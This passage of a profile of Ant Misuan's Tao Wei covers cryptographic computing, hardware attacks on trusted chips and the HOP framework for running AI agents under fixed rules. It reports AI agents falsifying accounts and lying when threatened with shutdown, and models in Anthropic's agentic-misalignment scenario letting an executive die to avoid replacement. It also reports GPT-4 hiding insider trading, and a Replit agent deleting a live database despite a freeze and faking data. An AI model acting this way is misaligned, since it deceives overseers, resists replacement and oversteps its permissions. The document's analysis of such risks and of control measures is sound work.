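Ant says that cryptographic computing took 1.21 times as long as the same work on unencrypted data in a one-terabyte job from TPC-DS, a standard set of business database queries. 环球网's *探索AI时代数据安全流通新范式 蚂蚁密算获世界互联网大会杰出贡献奖* (2025) gives Ant's figure for the cost of processing data, which is less than 1.5 times that of unencrypted computing at the same performance. The two figures are compatible, since a system can need more equipment to finish in nearly the same time.

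Both come from Wei or his company, and neither he nor Ant has named an outside tester. 数据猿 mentioned the 1.21 figure when describing a provincial science prize, but that doesn't mean the judges repeated the test. Wei also told 钛媒体 that the system had passed a compliance check at level four of China's five-level scheme for protecting information systems, but that check covers security rather than speed.

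The 1.21 figure also isn't directly comparable to PUMA's five minutes per token, because the first is for database queries and the second is for a language model, and the two methods make different assumptions about trust. In multiparty computation, the data stay split throughout, and people have to trust that the parties won't conspire. Cryptographic computing is much faster because the chip works on the decrypted data, but people have to trust the chip.

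That trust has limits. In 2025 several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can fit an inexpensive device between its processor and memory and extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD chips. The secrets included keys used to sign attestation reports, with which an attacker could forge the report the hospital relies on. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the technology's scope, but the people who run the data centre are among those Ant's customers most want to keep out. Wei and his colleagues had already shown at Baidu, with *COIN Attacks*, that the software around the chip can fail too.

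Wei says the system requires "zero additional trust" (主体信任零新增) in other organisations. If the design works as intended, this is fair as far as Ant's own staff are concerned. But the hospital must rely on the chip's maker to keep out anyone with physical access to the machine, which it would not need to do if the records stayed in its own building. The system may still be worthwhile for many customers, because the practical alternative is often to hand over unencrypted data or not to cooperate at all.

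### SecretFlow, Asterinas and Ant Misuan

Ant began working on private computing in 2016, several years before Wei arrived. In 2022 it released SecretFlow (隐语), an open-source toolkit. SecretFlow includes the code for PUMA and supports multiparty computation, federated learning and trusted execution environments. It also supports homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, and differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results so that they reveal little about any one person. According to 环球网, Ant's open-source work in this field has connected more than 20,000 developers and over 60 universities and research institutes.

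In June 2024 Ant founded Ant Misuan, with Wang Lei as chief executive, to sell cryptographic computing. The company's first main product was SecretFlow Cloud, which Ant announced in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. The service lets a company run its language model on rented computers without exposing the model to theft, and lets the company's customers send the model confidential questions. The model runs on graphics processors inside trusted execution environments. Ant promised in a press release that a new service would be ready in as little as ten minutes.

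Ant Misuan has since tried to supply the layers underneath too. One product is a card that adds encryption to existing AI processors without changes to the software that runs on them. Another is Asterinas (星绽), an open-source operating system written in Rust, the language Wei's team had used for enclaves at Baidu. An operating system can't avoid some unsafe operations, such as controlling hardware directly. Asterinas confines these to a small core, and the rest of the kernel is written in safe Rust. Its designers call this a framekernel. The design follows Wei's 2018 advice to keep unsafe code small and separate.

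The company describes Asterinas as far more secure than Linux. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that have been common in Linux, but Linux has had decades of use and repair, and only independent testing could settle the comparison. Wei's part in the project is hard to judge because dblp lists no paper on Asterinas under his name. He did co-author a 2024 paper on UnsafeCop, a method for finding memory errors in the unsafe parts of Rust programs.

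Ant Misuan's best-known applications are in finance. 环球网 reported that a lending project had served more than 13 million farmers. In another project, an insurer combined data about drivers and their electric cars to set premiums, which fell by an average of 8 percent for three-quarters of the owners. These are company figures, and they don't show how much of the benefit came from the encryption and how much from having more data.

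Wei tends to work with different researchers on different subjects. Cheng Hong and Wenguang Chen worked with him on PUMA and BumbleBee, and Hong also co-wrote most of Wei's recent papers on homomorphic encryption. Shoumeng Yan has written with him about trusted hardware, including a 2024 comparison of two protection systems for Arm processors. He and Ren have published on encrypted databases, biased AI models and deepfake detection, and their joint laboratory produced a white paper on AI security in 2020. Wei has also continued to publish with Chao Zhang, who led the work on CCFIR as a student at Peking University. Two of their papers appeared in 2023, one on finding flaws in Java programs and one on protecting neural networks from attackers who flip single bits in memory.

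### Honours and a seat on a national committee

Two of the honours in Wei's biographies belong to him, and two more recent ones belong to Ant Misuan.

| Year | Honour | Recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Data&Intelligence New Leader" | Tao Wei | His biography at Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 2022 | IDC "China CSO Hall of Fame" | Tao Wei | The same biography |
| 2025 | World Internet Conference Distinguished Contribution Award | Ant Misuan | China Daily and 环球网 |
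| 2026 | Zhejiang provincial first prize for scientific and technological progress | Ant Misuan | Interview in 数据猿 |

The biography attributes the 2021 title only to "authoritative media". IDC, which chose him in 2022, is a market-research firm whose analysts also contributed to a white paper promoting Ant's security aspects. "CSO" stands for chief security officer.

The 2025 award is the best documented of the four. Fourteen companies received it, and Ant Misuan was in the category for growth potential, alongside the robot maker Unitree and the carmaker Li Auto. The citation praised Ant Misuan for making the large-scale exchange of data low-cost and trustworthy. Alibaba, a major shareholder in Ant, co-founded the World Internet Conference.

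Wei also sits on China's national data expert advisory committee (国家数据专家咨询委员会), according to 数据猿. There he supports rules that would protect an organisation from liability for data it supplies if it has met its legal duties. He points to May 2025 regulations on data sharing between government departments, which make the department that uses the data responsible for its security. He also cites China's 2004 electronic signature law, which gave signatures legal force if the technology behind them was reliable, and argues that cryptographic computing meets the same test. His company would benefit if regulators agreed, since hospitals and government offices would have less reason to withhold their data.

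## What does he think would make AI dependable enough for companies?

Tao Wei argues that companies should build reliable systems around the AI models they have instead of waiting for one that never makes mistakes. He said this in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Ant Misuan announced the open-source release of High-Order Program (HOP), its framework for running AI workflows as structured programs. As 李文瑶 (2025) reported in *【2025WAIC】蚂蚁密算开源高阶程序HOP框架 探索大模型可靠应用*, he pointed out that individual people make mistakes too, yet human engineering has put people on the Moon. Chen Chun, a Zhejiang University professor at the same event, put the best models at 80 to 90 percent. He added that a model with no hallucinations (confident false statements) would be little more than a search tool.

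In December 2025 Wei called 99 percent reliability the starting point for industrial use. Ant Misuan sells the remedies he recommends, so his account of the problem is partly a sales pitch, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

### Why 90 percent is not enough

Suppose a job has ten steps, an error in any of them spoils the result, and the errors are independent. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Even at 99 percent per step, which is Wei's starting point, the job fails about 10 percent of the time.

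In his spring 2026 interview with 数据猿, Wei said that professional fields need a trustworthy expert rather than "a good student who scores 90". That September he compared general models to an excellent undergraduate, according to 钛媒体. A model can be highly capable without being dependable, and a well-known measure of AI progress shows how wide the gap can be. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

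Success half the time is far below Wei's standard. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50 percent success rate. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, its horizon at 99 percent would be only about 21 minutes. The assumption of constant risk is crude, but the example shows how a model can be extremely capable and still not be dependable enough to operate a payment system unsupervised.

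However, the rapid growth of time horizons weakens Wei's case a little. If the 99 percent horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 21 minutes to almost three hours in a year. Better models alone would then make many short office tasks dependable, and the extra engineering would matter mainly for long jobs and irreversible mistakes.

### Three losses of control

Wei told 数据猿 that companies face three losses of control. People lose control of AI when it ignores their instructions. AI loses control of its own work because it can't see a long job as a whole, can't return to an earlier correct state, and may never reach a working answer. Each repair also fills more of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, until the original purpose no longer fits. Companies lose control of their data when AI systems leak it.

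To illustrate the first, he described two experiments. In one, researchers told AI agents (models that can act through software tools) that their company might fail and that they would then be shut down. All the leading agents falsified the accounts and denied it when asked. In the other, a chief technology officer who planned to replace the agent was in danger from rising heat in a machine room. The agent decided in two seconds to let him die and spent the remaining time looking for a cover story.

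数据猿 names no study for either story. The second closely resembles a scenario in Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which tested 16 models from several developers. In that scenario, an executive who intended to replace the model was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Anthropic described the setup as contrived and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Wei's version omits both qualifications. It is also unclear where his figure of two seconds comes from, since the study measured how often models did harm, not how quickly they decided.

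The accounts story is harder to identify. A well-known 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was similar. GPT-4, acting as a trader for a struggling company, often used an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. But that experiment involved insider trading by one model, while Wei described false accounts by every leading agent, so he may have meant a different test. He concluded from the two stories that AI is an immature adolescent who is easily manipulated.

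In September 2026 Wei said that models break prohibitions written in ordinary language more than 80 percent of the time. 钛媒体, which reported this, does not name the test, the models or the kind of task, so readers can't check the figure. 科技行者 (2026), in *智能体规模化商用，蚂蚁密算如何为企业补上安全一环？*, covered a briefing by Wei at the same conference and described a milder problem. It said that a model that obeys only "most of the time" is not good enough for a rule such as "never delete the database".

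Both accounts could be true. A model that broke a rule in 15 percent of steps would break it at least once in about 80 percent of ten-step jobs. A test in which the rule conflicts with the model's goal would also produce far more violations than everyday use. Anthropic's study is better evidence for the underlying worry, because explicit instructions against harmful conduct reduced it but did not stop it.

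### How HOP works

Wei proposes enforcing firm rules outside the model. In HOP, an expert writes a specification, called a HopSpec, that sets out a job's purpose and rules. It can be structured only as sequences of steps, branches and loops. Fixed code carries out anything that must always happen, such as the required number of checks in an operating theatre. The program calls a model only where a step needs judgement, and it checks the result before moving on.

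One early use, according to Ant Misuan, was finding duplicate medical charges. A simple specification for that job might look like this:

1. Fixed code reads a hospital bill and confirms that the charges add up to the total.
2. A loop goes through every pair of charges from the same day.
3. The model judges whether the two descriptions refer to the same treatment and quotes the words it relied on.
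4. Fixed code confirms that the quoted words are in the bill. If they aren't, the model tries again, and a second failure sends the pair to a person.
5. If the model has judged the two charges to be the same, fixed code removes one of them.
6. Once every pair has a result, fixed code pays the bill.

The model cannot pay early, because only the last step can make a payment. Fixed control flow also guarantees that the program queries the model at the right point, but not that the model's answer is correct. Suppose a nurse dressed a wound in the morning and changed the dressing at night. The model might quote both entries correctly and still treat them as one treatment. Every check would pass, and the program would remove a legitimate charge.

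Better checks do help, as the ten-step job shows. Suppose each step is right 90 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of the errors without rejecting any correct work, and the model gets one independent second try. Each step is then right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and the whole job succeeds about 75 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. Unlimited retries would raise that only to about 80 percent, because the check would still miss 20 percent of errors.

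The gain is smaller if the errors are not independent. A model that misreads a contract may misread it again on the second try, and may approve the mistake if it also checks its own work. So the most useful checks rely on something outside the model, such as a calculation, a database record or a person.

### What dropping "goto" does and doesn't guarantee

Wei bans "goto", an instruction that jumps to another point in a program. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that sequence, branch and loop are enough to express any logic. 数据猿 credits this result to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and dates it to 1968. In a letter that year, Dijkstra argued that goto made programs hard to follow, and he cited Jacopini for the proof.

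The difference matters because Wei is making a claim about safety, that without goto nobody can get around the key checks. But the theorem shows only that the three structures are sufficient, and a badly written branch can skip a check just as easily as a jump can. The restriction makes every path through the program easier to see, but someone still has to confirm that each path to a payment includes the check. Wei called for this kind of proof in his 2018 DEF CON China talk.

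The expert must also think of the right rules. Wei says that people will write specifications instead of code, and that "the specification is the source code". This could solve a problem, since doctors and auditors often can't read the code that runs an agent, and programmers can't judge the medical or financial rules in it. But if a doctor forgets to write down a rule, the program will lack it too.

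### Letting agents explore safely

A rigid program is of little use when nobody knows the right steps in advance, so HOP lets an agent try things in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where every action is reversible. The result reaches the real system only after it passes a check. Wei compared ordinary agents to a master craftsman who works from start to finish with an apprentice, doing whatever comes to mind. He said HOP is more like a production line, where workers can experiment at each station but can't skip the inspections.

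ITBear科技资讯's *蚂蚁密算WAIC发布HOP 3.0* (2026) illustrated the danger with an accident that happened to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. He had told an agent from the coding company Replit to freeze all changes, but it deleted his live database and produced fake data, damaging records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. If the agent had had access only to a copy, Lemkin could have discarded it. A sandbox is less helpful for actions such as emailing someone or negotiating with a supplier, because the outcome depends on how a real person responds.

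Wei expects the need for exploration to shrink. At first the model and an expert work out a specification together. Later the system tries specifications that have already worked and explores only if they fail. Eventually a well-understood job runs entirely on fixed rules. That would make it predictable and cheap to run, but it would then be ordinary software, which works poorly when the rules or the data change.

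### The evidence for HOP

Ant Misuan launched HOP 3.0 in July 2026. 吴典 (2026), in *蚂蚁密算发布高阶智能体架构HOP 3.0*, quoted Wei as saying he wanted companies to find industrial AI affordable and feel safe using it. 网易's *让智能体自主探索而不越界，蚂蚁密算开源可信原生智能体HOP 3.0* (2026) reported HOP 3.0's open-source release on 11 September.

ITBear科技资讯 published the company's test results for "complex research and development processes". HOP scored 100 percent for complete outputs, successful generation and agreement between the code and its requirements. It also used 13 percent fewer tokens, and failures fell by 50 percent with strong models and 91.7 percent with ordinary ones.

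The report doesn't give the number of tasks, the models or the system that HOP was compared with. The number of tasks is especially important for the scores of 100 percent, because a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. Twenty in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 14 percent. A drop from 12 failures to one would produce the reported fall of 91.7 percent, so the samples may have been small. It is also unclear how any failures remained if every generation succeeded, unless the company counted faults that the system later repaired.

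No outside test of HOP has come to light, so there is no good evidence that it reaches 99 percent on real company work. The general approach has wider support. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a very similar design, in which a program runs the workflow and calls a model only at steps that need reasoning, so that guarantees about the workflow come from the program rather than the model. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns companies' standard operating procedures into executable pseudo-code for AI agents. These projects suggest that Wei has identified a real problem, but they don't test his product.

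### Can a model tell when it will fail?

A check would be more useful if it could warn of trouble before the model had finished. Wei is the fifth of eight authors on *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about such early warnings that researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant wrote with Ant's support. The paper studied four openly available reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The questions came mainly from mathematics competitions.

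The researchers first divided each model's chain of working into stages and compared the density of confident phrases, such as "I think it's correct", with that of uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". When uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones, the final answer was wrong every time. When confident phrases were in the majority, it was right 80 to 98 percent of the time. In one model, the balance between the two was already informative after the first 2 percent of the working.

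They then looked inside the models before the models began working out an answer. As a model processes a question, it produces a long list of numbers that represents it. A simple classifier trained on those numbers predicted with about 97 to 99 percent accuracy whether the model would eventually solve the question.

Zhang and colleagues used both signals to stop hopeless attempts and have the model briefly outline an approach instead. With the better method for each model, this cut token use on questions the model got wrong by 62.7 to 93.6 percent, while overall accuracy fell by no more than 3.1 percentage points. A general instruction to give up on questions that were too hard had almost no effect, which modestly supports Wei's view that written instructions are a weak form of control.

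The paper does not show that a model understands its own limits, because the signals may partly reflect how hard a question is, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Competition problems also have definite answers, which an insurance dispute may lack. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see the model's internal numbers or full working, so it couldn't use either method.

Wei also co-wrote a 2025 paper with several of the same researchers on whether a model's internal state shows that it is about to leak its confidential instructions. His co-authors included Zhenyu Zhong, from his Baidu team, and Chao Zhang, from his Peking University group.

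### Trusted Intelligence Fabric and Misuan One

HOP controls what an agent does, but it doesn't hide the data from whoever runs the computer. In April 2026 Ant Misuan combined HOP with cryptographic computing in an architecture called Trusted Intelligence Fabric (可信智能Fabric). It has four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interface | Lets people describe what they need in ordinary conversation |
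| Execution | Divides the job among many specialised agents, which Wei calls an "intelligent ant colony" |
| Support | Supplies knowledge, data and connections to other software |
| Cryptographic computing | Keeps the data protected throughout |

Wei told 数据猿 that expertise is as isolated as data. Hospitals and banks may be reluctant to share the rules their specialists have developed, so the architecture is meant to protect those rules too. According to 钛媒体, it also protects prompts and an agent's memory and intermediate results.

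Misuan One (密算一号) is the cloud platform built on this architecture. Ant Misuan launched it in September 2026 at Alibaba's Yunqi conference in Hangzhou and opened it to a first group of selected customers. Companies can use it to organise data, ask questions about it, build models from it and run industry-specific agents. Ant Misuan has prepared agents for tasks such as group-insurance claims and the review of medical-insurance bills.

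It is too early to judge how well the platform works. 科技行者 reported that cryptographic computing was not yet in large-scale use. Liu Qianwei, Ant Misuan's president, said it would move from pilot projects to routine use as standards, technology and national data infrastructure matured.

Even a perfect platform would protect only the people who used it. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot bypasses both HOP and the encryption. 钛媒体 cited a July 2026 report in which IBM found "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, in 43 percent of data breaches, twice the share of a year earlier.

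### Insuring the mistakes that remain

Wei doesn't expect any of this to remove every error. He told 数据猿 that absolute safety would cost too much, and that ordinary software and cloud services already raise the question of who pays for a mistake. He proposes to deal with that question for AI through contracts and insurance.

An insurer first needs to know how often the system fails and how much each failure costs. Wei suggests that a company run its old process and the AI side by side until it has enough data. If the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, costing 500 yuan each on average, the expected loss is 5 yuan a claim, and the insurer can set a premium a little above that. Wei adds that such insurance needs cryptographic computing, presumably because insurers would have to examine confidential business records.

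The plan suits mistakes that are small, frequent and unrelated, and AI errors may be none of these. Car insurance works because most drivers don't crash at once, but if a thousand companies use the same model, one faulty update could cause losses at all of them on the same day. An update also makes the old failure data less useful, and an insurer may learn nothing from 10,000 ordinary claims about a rare disaster such as a deleted database. The insurer would probably need to cap its payouts and ask for new tests after major changes to the model.

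### A general engine of intellect

Wei spoke more broadly about AI in *Cyber Dialogue* (赛博对话), a video podcast that Sina released in clips in October 2026. He called AI a "general engine of intellect" (通用智力引擎) that would reach almost every field, a phrase he had used at the HOP launch in 2025. 新浪财经 reported his view that AI was no longer a passive tool. He said that it offers its own opinions at work and occasionally slacks off, and that people also use it as a teacher and confide in it. In his view, how much they get out of it depends on the role they give it.

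In another clip, he recommended AI as a third party that can find the blind spots in a person's thinking and help people see each other's point of view. This conflicts somewhat with his description of AI in the spring as an easily manipulated adolescent, because such a model may simply agree with the person asking. In the headline of a third clip, he called a leaked AI account worse than a stolen bank card. The caption gives no reason, but in September he had warned that attackers could extract private conversations and trade secrets from AI services. Such a leak can't be undone, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card.
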